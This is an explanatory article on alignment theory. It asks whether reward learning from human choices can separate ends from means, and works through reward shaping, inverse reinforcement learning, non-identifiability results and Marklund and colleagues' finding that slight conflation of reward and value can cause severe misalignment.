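# Can AI systems tell ends from means in human choices, and what happens if they get it slightly wrong?

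## What is the difference between choosing something as an end and as a means?

People choose some things as ends, for their own sake, and others as means, because they expect them to lead to something else. An AI system that learns its goals only from human choices can't directly observe this difference, because the choice looks the same either way. If the system guesses wrong, it can pursue the means to what a person wanted without ever reaching the end. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

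*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by watching what she chooses. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may simply like vegetables more, in which case she chose them as an end. Or she may dislike them and much prefer ice cream, but eat vegetables as a means to health because she believes they are better for her. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. If it cooks more vegetables in the second case, it keeps serving her a dish she dislikes when she might have had something both tasty and healthy.

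An *end* is something a person wants for its own sake, and a *means* is something she wants because she believes it leads to an end. (Much of the literature calls these "terminal goals" and "instrumental goals".) Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), an early statement of the distinction in writing on alignment, describes instrumental values as "desirable strictly conditional on their anticipated consequences". His example is a man who wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to expect that the penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish for her to live doesn't depend on any such prediction.

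Yudkowsky immediately saw a flaw in this. The brother wouldn't save his sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, but that hardly makes her life a mere means. So he used a small mathematical model in which one function scores outcomes and a separate set of probabilities links actions to outcomes. Suppose the sister's survival scores 1, her death scores 0, and penicillin raises her chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9. Giving it is then the better action. If penicillin instead lowered her chance from 0.9 to 0.3, withholding it would be better, even though the scores are the same. The scores represent the ends, while the means depend on both the scores and the probabilities, which represent beliefs about the facts.

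People readily drop a means when they learn that it no longer serves their end. Someone who has pocketed his car keys to go and buy chocolate takes them out again when he hears that the shop has none left. Yudkowsky also remarks that every driver wants the car door open, but nobody spends all day opening car doors. An AI system that treated opening the car door as an end might keep opening it.

He was less optimistic that people could report the difference. English uses "want" for both. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to longer and happier lives. So it isn't obvious that an AI system could tell ends from means by asking people.

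### Reward and value in chess

Researchers define the distinction precisely using terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. Chess is a useful example because everyone agrees on what the end is.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a position in chess. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as moving a knight. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state after an action. Several positions may follow a knight move, because the player can't be sure how the opponent will reply. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as "take any undefended piece, and otherwise push a pawn".

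A *reward function* gives each state, or each pair of state and action, a score that expresses what the person wants for its own sake. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, uses chess as an example. Leaving draws aside, the reward is 1 for every winning position, −1 for every losing position and 0 for every other position. Keeping the queen earns no reward in itself, because the player cares about it only as a means of winning.

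To compare policies one needs a single number for each. Marklund and colleagues use the *long-run average reward*, which is the reward per step that a policy $\pi$ earns if it runs for ever:

$$r_\pi = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r(S_0) + r(S_1) + \cdots + r(S_{n-1})\big]}{n}$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. Take a player who starts a new game whenever one ends, spends 40 steps on each and wins three games out of four. Her average is $(0.75 - 0.25)/40 = 0.0125$ per step. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest average, which Marklund and colleagues write as $r_*$. Time counts for a lot in this number. A reward of 100 that comes round once in 1,000 steps adds 0.1 to the average, a tenth of what a reward of 1 on every step would add.

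The *value* of a state is, roughly, the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the optimal policy. Since the future has no end, a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit, so the definition subtracts the best average from each reward and adds up what remains:

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1^-} \mathbb{E}\big[(r(S_0) - r_*) + \gamma\,(r(S_1) - r_*) + \gamma^2\,(r(S_2) - r_*) + \cdots\big]$$

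Here the agent starts in state $s$ ($S_0 = s$) and follows the optimal policy. The factor $\gamma$, just below 1, shrinks later terms slightly so that the sum stays finite, and the limit then removes the shrinking. The value measures how good a starting point the state is. Suppose a player wins half her games with best play from a level position and 95 per cent when she is a queen ahead. Her expected result is 0 from the level position and $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ when she is a queen ahead. Both positions have a reward of 0, but if the two games will last equally long, the position with the extra queen has a value 0.9 higher.

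One more term, *advantage*, compares an action with the best action in the same state:

$$A_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$$

where $Q_*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing optimally afterwards. The best move has an advantage of zero and any worse move has a negative one. A blunder that throws away the extra queen and leaves the game level has an advantage of about −0.9. Some researchers prefer to work with the negative of advantage, which they call *regret*.

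Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, apply this to a machine that learns from a chess player's choices. When the player compares two stretches of play, she may often pick the one in which she captures her opponent's queen. The machine should still learn that her only goal is to win. If it learns that capturing queens is rewarding in itself, it may pass up a checkmate to take a queen.

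Alice's supper has the same structure, which can be shown with made-up numbers. Taste is the immediate reward, and health comes later, through value. An Alice who likes vegetables gives them 2 for taste, gives ice cream 0, and doesn't think about health. An Alice who eats for her health gives vegetables −1 for taste and ice cream 1, but expects the vegetables to bring her 4 in later health. Both choose vegetables by a margin of 2. If the assistant then finds an ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables, the Alice who likes vegetables still prefers them by 2, but the Alice who eats for her health prefers the new ice cream, by 5 to 3.

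### How machines learn goals from people

Chess is unusual in that somebody can write down the reward function in a line. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the contrasting cases of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it isn't clear how to turn the readings of the robot's sensors into a suitable score. Researchers therefore often estimate the reward function from human choices, ratings or behaviour, and this is *reward learning*. Its product is a *proxy reward function*, the one that the AI system actually optimises in place of the true one. (A reward function that an engineer writes by hand is a proxy too, if it departs from what people want.)

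Christiano and colleagues popularised learning from comparisons. While their agent practised a task in simulation, the system showed a person pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person said which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. A neural network's estimate of the reward function was then adjusted so that the preferred clips had more total reward, and the agent was trained to earn as much of that estimated reward as possible. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour. The formula behind the estimate turns a difference in total reward into a probability of choice, much as a difference in Elo ratings predicts who will win a game of chess.

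This took little human effort. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward on simulated robot tasks, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The approach is the basis of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and Van Roy notes that this kind of choice data has played an important part in guiding modern AI products.

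*Inverse reinforcement learning* works from behaviour, without asking anyone questions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as a possible use. A driver balances many considerations, and the exact trade-offs may be hard to write down, but a machine can watch an expert make them. The paper treats the expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features. The method needs a person who can perform the task, which was one reason Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons. Few people could demonstrate how to steer a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, but people can recognise when it moves well.

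An assistant that learns from comparisons might show Alice two menus and ask which she prefers. One that uses inverse reinforcement learning might watch what she takes out of the fridge. Both would observe that she chooses vegetables. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) treated the fact that many reward functions can fit the same observed behaviour as a key issue.

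### Two claims about getting it slightly wrong

Sometimes a proxy reward function gives a state credit for what a person expects to come after it. Marklund and colleagues say that such a proxy *conflates* reward and value, and the degree of conflation is the weight of value in the mixture of the two. They argue that conflation can do harm in certain environments, contrary to the plausible hypothesis that an agent rewarded in states people value would go about its tasks roughly as people would, with some extra encouragement along the way.

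They make two claims that matter for the question of whether AI systems can tell ends from means, and what happens if they can't quite:

1. Future AI systems may be able to separate ends from means in human choices, but perfect separation may be too difficult.
2. Even a slight conflation of the two can be disastrous.

Marklund and colleagues prove the second claim for a single example. It has three states: a common state where the agent spends most of its time, a means with a small negative reward, and an end with a large positive reward. When the end's reward is large enough and the end is hard enough to revisit, an agent that optimises a proxy reward that slightly conflates means and ends goes to the means and stays there forever. It then earns the lowest average true reward possible under any policy, which they call *severe misalignment*. They expect similar trouble in many more complex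 environments but leave a more general result to future work.

The first claim is a conjecture. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of reward learning can fail to separate ends from means, but they give no argument that every method must fall short. The conference version, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), keeps the same cautious wording: "perfect disentanglement may be too difficult". Earlier work by Marklund and Van Roy gives some reason for optimism. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, a different model of choice can recover a person's ends even when her beliefs about the world are mistaken. The proof does not settle whether real people, and the limited data one can collect from them, come close enough to those assumptions.

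The worry about slight errors depends on two claims. The first is that no method can separate ends from means perfectly, since a perfect method would leave no mixture to do damage. The second is that slight mixtures do serious damage in more than a few unusual environments. Otherwise, a system that separated the two imperfectly might be good enough nearly everywhere.

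## Why do the same choices fit different ends?

Many everyday choices are as ambiguous as Alice's supper. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, someone who picks one car over another may enjoy driving it more, or may just expect it to age better.

How many sets of ends fit a person's choices depends on what an AI system already knows about her. Even if she plans perfectly, in a world that she and the system both understand, her choices fit more than one set of ends. If the system doesn't know what she believes, many more fit. If it doesn't know how well she turns her beliefs and ends into actions, every set of ends fits.

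### A perfect planner in a known world

In the easiest case, Alice knows exactly how each food affects her health, and so does her assistant. She always picks the meal that best serves her ends, and the assistant has watched her long enough to predict every choice she makes.

Some of the ambiguity that remains is harmless. If all her rewards doubled, Alice would choose the same meals, and the assistant should still help her in the same way. But a reward of zero everywhere also fits her behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. For rewards that depend only on the state, a derivation by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the answer to one inequality, which has to hold for every state $s$ and action $a$:

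$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V_\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_\pi(s')$$

$V_\pi(s')$ is the future reward that the person collects from state $s'$ if she keeps following her policy $\pi$. The condition requires her action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because both sides are then zero, and so do a great many other reward functions. Ng and Russell suggested picking one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a heuristic, and nothing in the person's behaviour shows that it picks her real ends.

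The ambiguity that matters most for ends and means comes from a theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding reward for progress so that an agent learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, wanted to know which additions are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and add the following to the reward for each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

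$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged for any choice of potentials.

It works because the additions cancel. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a path through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$. The additions sum to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

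and the potentials in between drop out. If every path ends in the same place, then every path from $s_0$ gets the same bonus, so the bonus can't favour one over another.

A full proof takes only a few more lines, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, goes through step by step. The value of an action, $Q_*(s,a)$, is the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of that equation, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

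$$Q_*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q_*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This equation has the same form, with the shaped reward in place of $r$ and $Q_* - \Phi$ in place of $Q_*$. So shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in a state $s$, and the best action stays the best. It also subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every policy in that state, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

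Klassen's slides also show what happens when a designer adds reward carelessly. An agent on a bicycle gets 100 for reaching a goal and -1 for each move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward followed by a move back now earns $(-1+3) + (-1) = 1$, so the agent does better by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer uses potentials instead, the move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained, and the two moves total -2, as they did before any reward was added.

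Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may lead to worse policies unless one assumes something more about the world. Designers can use the theorem to add hints safely. But it also shows why a person's ends are hard to work out from her behaviour, since each reward function that fits her behaviour comes with a family of others that fit it too, one for every way of assigning potentials to states.

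One member of this family matters more than the rest. Set the potential of each state equal to its value under the best policy, so $\Phi = V_*$. The average shaped reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_*(s')\big] - V_*(s) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s) = A_*(s,a)$$

which is the advantage. Ng and colleagues singled this potential out as especially desirable, according to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. It makes learning very easy, because the immediate reward alone now shows which action is best, and the agent never has to look ahead. A designer who has a rough idea of the values can use that as the potential. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid in which an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction.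 The estimate of value there was simply minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

The Alice who eats vegetables for her health is thinking many years ahead. Another Alice doesn't think about the future at all and gets an immediate reward for eating whichever food happens to be healthiest. If the second Alice's rewards equal the first Alice's advantages, the two will eat identical meals for the rest of their lives, as long as the world stays as it is.

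### When the world changes

A short corridor shows what can go wrong when it doesn't. Its three rooms are numbered 1 to 3 from west to east, and a door at the east end of room 3 leads to the street. In each room, a person can step east or west. She wants to get outside quickly, so each step she takes inside has a reward of −1, and the street has a value of 0. Without discounting, the values of rooms 1, 2 and 3 are −3, −2 and −1, the negative of the number of steps to the street.

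Stepping east from room 2 gives a reward of −1 and leads to a room with a value of −1, so its advantage is $-1 + (-1) - (-2) = 0$. The advantage of stepping west from room 2 is $-1 + (-3) - (-2) = -2$. The third column of the table lists the other advantages. An agent that optimises the true reward and an agent that optimises the advantages both walk east until they are outside, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them.

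Then builders brick up the east door and open one at the west end of room 1. The person's ends stay the same. She still wants to get out, and every step still carries a penalty of 1.

| Room and step | True reward | Advantage in the old corridor | Where the step now leads | Shaped reward in next-state form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, west | −1 | −1 | street | 2 |
| Room 1, east | −1 | 0 | room 2 | 0 |
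| Room 2, west | −1 | −2 | room 1 | −2 |
| Room 2, east | −1 | 0 | room 3 | 0 |
| Room 3, west | −1 | −2 | room 2 | −2 |
| Room 3, east | −1 | 0 | room 3 (wall) | −1 |

The agent with the true reward turns round and leaves by the west door. The agent with the old advantages still gets 0 for every step east and loses something for every step west. Even if it starts in room 1, right beside the new door, it walks to the far end of the corridor and pushes against the bricks forever. This behaviour is optimal under its own reward, but it loses 1 on every step under the person's reward.

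The failure depends on how the second reward is written. The third column gives each pair of room and step a fixed number, calculated for a corridor in which "east from room 3" meant "outside". The last column recalculates the reward with Ng and colleagues' formula, using the old values as potentials but the state that the step actually leads to. Pushing against the bricks now earns −1 every time, and stepping west out of room 1 earns $-1 + 0 - (-3) = 2$. From room 3, the way out earns −2 in total, which is better than staying for ever, so this agent leaves too. The next-state form is safe in every world because the potentials cancel along any path.

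Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) made this point more generally in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a deterministic world, one can write a shaped reward using only states and actions, because the action fixes the next state. If the world changes so that the same action leads to a different state, that reward is no longer a shaped version of the true one, and the theorem no longer applies. They call the advantage a "heavily *entangled*" reward because it scores each action against the best policy for one particular world.

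An observer who knows how likely each result of an action is faces even more candidate reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a change called *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a knight move in chess leads to one of two positions with equal chance. Adding 5 to the reward for reaching the first and subtracting 5 from the reward for reaching the second leaves the move exactly as attractive as before. But if the opponent changes his habits and the first position now follows 80 per cent of the time, the altered reward function rates the move higher than the original does by $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$, though nothing the player cares about has changed.

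Skalse and colleagues also point out that it often doesn't matter which of several reward functions a system has learned, as long as they all lead to the same result in the intended use. The old advantages worked well for steering an agent through the old corridor, and failed only when somebody used them in a new one. This ambiguity therefore matters mainly for AI systems that will act in circumstances their teachers weren't in, or that will find options their teachers didn't have, such as the healthier ice cream that Alice's assistant ought to look for.

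Fu and colleagues narrow the possible rewards to those that depend on the state alone. They proved that, under a condition on the environment's layout, such a reward gives the right behaviour in every world if it explains the behaviour in one. The proof needs an expert who takes better actions more often, so that the frequency of each action shows how much better it is. In the corridor, the restriction rules out the advantages because they score east and west differently in the same room. The restriction also assumes that the person doesn't care how she gets anywhere, which may be wrong for someone who enjoys the walk. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch obtained a related result for behaviour in two sufficiently different environments.

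The shaping theorem doesn't show that mixing value into reward is safe. Shaping with $\Phi = V_*$ does no harm in the world it was made for, but shaping subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves, and conflation doesn't. The additions to a shaped reward therefore cancel when the agent goes round in a circle or sits in a promising state, whereas a conflated reward gives the agent extra credit for every step it spends there.

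### Unknown beliefs

So far the assistant has known what Alice believes, because she believed the truth. If her beliefs might be false, her choices are harder to interpret, because the same choice could come from one end and a true belief or from a different end and a false belief.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a simple case. Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Perhaps he wants anchovies. Or perhaps he wants tuna and thinks the can contains tuna.

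An example from Marklund and Van Roy shows how a false belief can lead a machine to the wrong ends. A person wants a robot in a grid to reach a treasure as quickly as possible. She sees two short clips. In clip A the robot takes one step left, away from the treasure, and in clip B it takes two steps right, towards it. If she thinks the left edge is a dead end, she will prefer B. If she thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she will prefer A.

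In a made-up example, the robot starts on the second of ten squares in a row, and the treasure is on the tenth. If the left edge is a dead end, clip A leaves the robot nine steps from the treasure, for a total of ten, while clip B leaves it six steps away, for a total of eight. If the grid wraps around, clip A leaves the robot one step away, for a total of two. After clip B, the quickest route is to turn back and cross the left edge, for a total of six. The two people therefore pick opposite clips, even though both want the treasure quickly.

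Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, but the person thinks it does and picks A, which sends the robot into a dead end. Marklund and Van Roy point out that if a machine has the correct layout, assumes that she has it too, and treats her choices as judgements of advantage, it will infer a large reward at the left end of the grid, mistaking her means for an end. Their own model of choice, which estimates her expectations separately from her rewards, avoided this mistake in simulations.

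Economists and statisticians studied this problem long before AI researchers did. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed that, under ideal conditions, a person's beliefs can be separated from her desires using only her choices. If her preferences among possible acts satisfy his axioms, she chooses as if she assigned probabilities to the ways the world might be and utilities to what might happen to her. Her preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and they determine the utilities except for the choice of unit and zero point.

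Bets can separate what a person believes from what she wants. She could be offered a choice between a prize if the grid wraps around and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If she bets on the grid, she thinks it more likely than not that the grid wraps around. Her choice doesn't depend on how much she likes treasure.

Savage's result needs two things that reward learning usually lacks. The first is a very rich set of choices, including many imaginary ones. A person comparing clips of a robot, for example, never gets to bet on the layout of the grid. The second is the assumption that a prize is worth the same to the person however the world turns out. Without that assumption, you can halve the probability of some outcome, double the value of everything at stake in it, and predict exactly the same choices.

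In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that anyone who studies real decisions normally faces this problem. Many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same observed choices, so choice data alone can't separate them. Economists had usually got round this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. The machine in the grid relied on the same assumption, which is why it put the reward in the wrong place.

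A case from de Font-Reaulx shows how the trade-off works. Miriam gets a flu jab. She doesn't enjoy being vaccinated, and the jab's value to her is how much she thinks it lowers her chance of catching flu, multiplied by how bad flu would be. Suppose she would put up with a nuisance of up to 1.5 to get it. She may think that flu would be a harm of 10 and the jab lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, or that flu would be a harm of 50 and the jab lowers the risk by 3 points. Either way, the jab is worth 1.5 to her. Now suppose her assistant can buy an air filter that really does cut the risk by 10 points, at a price of 3 on the same scale. The filter is worth 5 to her if flu would be a harm of 50, which makes it a bargain, but only 1 if flu would be a harm of 10.

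De Font-Reaulx adds that current methods of inverse reinforcement learning might overlook the role of flu altogether. A system that observes Miriam choosing the jab may infer only that being vaccinated is rewarding for her. It would then have no basis for inferring that she cares about avoiding flu, or for predicting what she would want if better protection became available.

He sees a partial answer in *Bayesian theory of mind*, an approach from cognitive science in which an observer starts with probabilities for what a person believes and wants, then updates them based on what the person does. If the system already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably picked up the wrong can. This seems right, but if the system learned Ben's tastes from his earlier shopping, the same doubt applies to those choices, since he may have misread those labels too. Manski's remedy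 was to ask people directly how likely they think various outcomes are.

### Unknown rationality

Someone who knows what she wants, and has true beliefs about how to get it, may still act against her goals. The made-up Alice who eats for her health normally chooses vegetables, because the later health benefit is worth 4 to her and the taste she gives up is worth only 2. One evening she chooses ice cream. Perhaps the health benefit is really worth only 1.5 to her, less than the 2 she gains in taste. Or it is worth the full 4, but when choosing she gives later benefits only three-eighths of their proper weight, which also makes 1.5. The assistant should buy more ice cream if she cares little about her health, but if she was short-sighted, she might well be glad if it bought none.

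Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning settle such cases by assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most work assumes people discount the future at a steady rate and are neutral about risk, though much behavioural science research finds otherwise. One could try to improve on this by having a system learn how a person makes decisions at the same time as it learns what she wants.

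Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to infer her preferences. They describe her by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which contains all her rationality, irrationality and bias. The planner turns the reward function into a policy that describes her behaviour, $p(R) = \pi$. Their result holds even if the observer knows her environment and policy perfectly, so that watching her any longer would teach it nothing.

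The first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy the person follows, which is enough to prove the theorem. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

They use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show the practical consequence. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. For any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. So an agent that knows nothing about how rational people are can't find even a cautious policy that is sure to keep regret low.

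A result this sweeping invites an obvious answer. Scientists face countless theories that fit their data and get by because they prefer simple ones. A planner that ignores what a person wants sounds like a contrivance, and a preference for simplicity, Occam's razor, ought to remove it. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann was to show that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they give three simple pairs that fit any policy:

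- The person has no ends at all, because her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner just outputs her policy.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does in each state and 0 for anything else, and her planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing what she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

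All three pairs are about as short as a pair can be. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Alice would do has 1,000 lines. No pair that fits her can be much shorter than that, because applying its planner to its reward reproduces her behaviour. Each of these three pairs needs only that program and a few extra lines.

The greedy pair is the one that matters here, because it treats everything a person does as an end. On this account, Alice eats vegetables for their own sake, and Miriam gets a jab because she wants to be vaccinated for its own sake. In the corridor, the greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for each step east and 0 for each step west, so an agent that optimised this reward would end up against the bricks, as the agent with the old advantages did. A system that prefers simple explanations has no reason to look for what a person's actions are meant to achieve.

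A fourth, more alarming pair reverses both the true planner and the true reward. It describes a person who wants the opposite of everything she really wants, and who pursues it as badly as she really pursues her ends well. This pair produces identical behaviour, and its program is longer by at most a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's ends from their exact opposite.

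Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three simple ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. The true pair has to record how far each of a person's decisions falls short. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate account of those people would have to specify the size of this bias for each kind of good and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They admit that complexity depends on the programming language, and that one could design a perverse language in which the true pair is the shortest. But the reversed pair is a problem in any reasonable language, whether or not the conjecture is true.

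Other measures of simplicity help little. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the pair with no ends is still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that one could still build similar pairs by splitting the complexity between the two.

To resolve this ambiguity, a system needs assumptions about people that don't come from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must have some, since they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. One familiar assumption is that people are rational apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is too strong, because real mistakes are systematic,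 and they hope a weaker assumption will do. Asking people about themselves isn't fully reliable either. They cite evidence that the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

They suggest looking inside the decision process, using the example of a poker player, also called Alice. She holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. Her opponent Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his manner that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could check whether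 it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that requires knowing what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is hard in a program with clear labels and much harder in a brain. One could also watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that drawing any conclusion from that already relies on normative assumptions.

The theorem applies to a system that has nothing to go on except behaviour and a preference for simplicity. No one has to build a system like that, so the theorem doesn't prove that machines can't learn human ends. Skalse and Abate similarly say that the silly solutions appear when a system learns the reward and the model of behaviour together, from a single stream of data, with a bias towards making the two jointly simple. They contrast this with experiments in which Shah and colleagues (2019) learned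 the two in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

Skalse and Abate still think it will never be realistic to remove all ambiguity, or all mistakes in the model of behaviour, outside very narrow domains. This supports Marklund and colleagues' conjecture that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult, although it too is a judgement rather than a theorem. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. A system with a fairly good model of Alice's weaknesses might therefore infer her ends fairly accurately.

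## How does standard reward learning turn means into ends?

The standard method of reward learning assumes that a person who compares two clips of behaviour judges only what happens during the clips. But people also think about what will probably happen next. When they do, the method attributes the rewards they expect later to the states shown in the clips, and so mistakes a means for an end.

### The standard method

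The video clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to people were *segments*, short sequences of states and actions:

$$h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, s_T)$$

When a person compares two segments, $h$ and $h'$, the method assumes that her choice depends on each one's *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it:

$$G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t)$$

She doesn't always pick the segment with the higher partial return, because people slip up and some pairs are nearly tied. The probability that she picks $h$ is

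$$\tilde p(h \succ h') = \sigma\big(G(h) - G(h')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the two partial returns are equal, she picks $h$ half the time. If $h$ is better by 1, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 2, 88 per cent.

The learner doesn't know $r$, so it looks for the reward function $\hat r$ under which the recorded choices are most likely. Let $D$ be the set of recorded choices, with $y = 1$ where the person picked $h$ and $y = 0$ where she picked $h'$. The learner minimises

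$$L(\hat r) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(h,h',y)\in D}\Big[\,y \ln \tilde p(h \succ h') + (1-y)\ln \tilde p(h' \succ h)\Big]$$

with $\hat r$ in place of $r$ in the partial returns. Suppose people see one pair 100 times and pick $h$ 73 times. The loss for that pair is lowest when $\hat r$ makes $h$ better by $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. Real data sets contain many different pairs, each usually shown once or a few times, and a neural network has to find one set of rewards that fits them all as well as possible.

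Anything that sways the person has to turn up somewhere in the fitted rewards, because the formula contains nothing else.

### What the formula leaves out

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, the car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

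In chess, every clip that stops before the end of a game has a partial return of 0, so the formula predicts that a player is equally likely to choose winning a queen or losing one.

Marklund and Van Roy proposed a different score, the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value that the person attaches to the segment's last state:

$$B(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

The probability of a choice has the same form as before, with $B$ in place of $G$:

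$$p_*(h \succ h') = \sigma\big(B(h) - B(h')\big)$$

If a scrape has a reward of $-1$ and a crash has a reward of $-50$, the car heading for the wall scores $0 - 50 = -50$, and the car that got away scores $-1 + 0 = -1$. The person now prefers the scrape, as one would expect.

### Clips of a single step

Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. Marklund and colleagues showed that, in one simple setting, the fitted reward then equals the value function up to a constant. In this setting, each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state $s_0$, one leading to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. The learner has unlimited data and can give each state any reward, and a chain of states that people have compared connects any two states.

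The proof is short:

1. Both clips start in $s_0$, so the reward there cancels from the person's comparison. She picks the step to $s_1$ with probability
$$\sigma\big(r(s_0) + V(s_1) - r(s_0) - V(s_1')\big) = \sigma\big(V(s_1) - V(s_1')\big)$$
2. The learner adds the fitted reward of the last state to $\hat r(s_0)$ to score each clip. Since $\hat r(s_0)$ is the same for both clips, it cancels too, and the learner's prediction is
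$$\sigma\big(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')\big)$$
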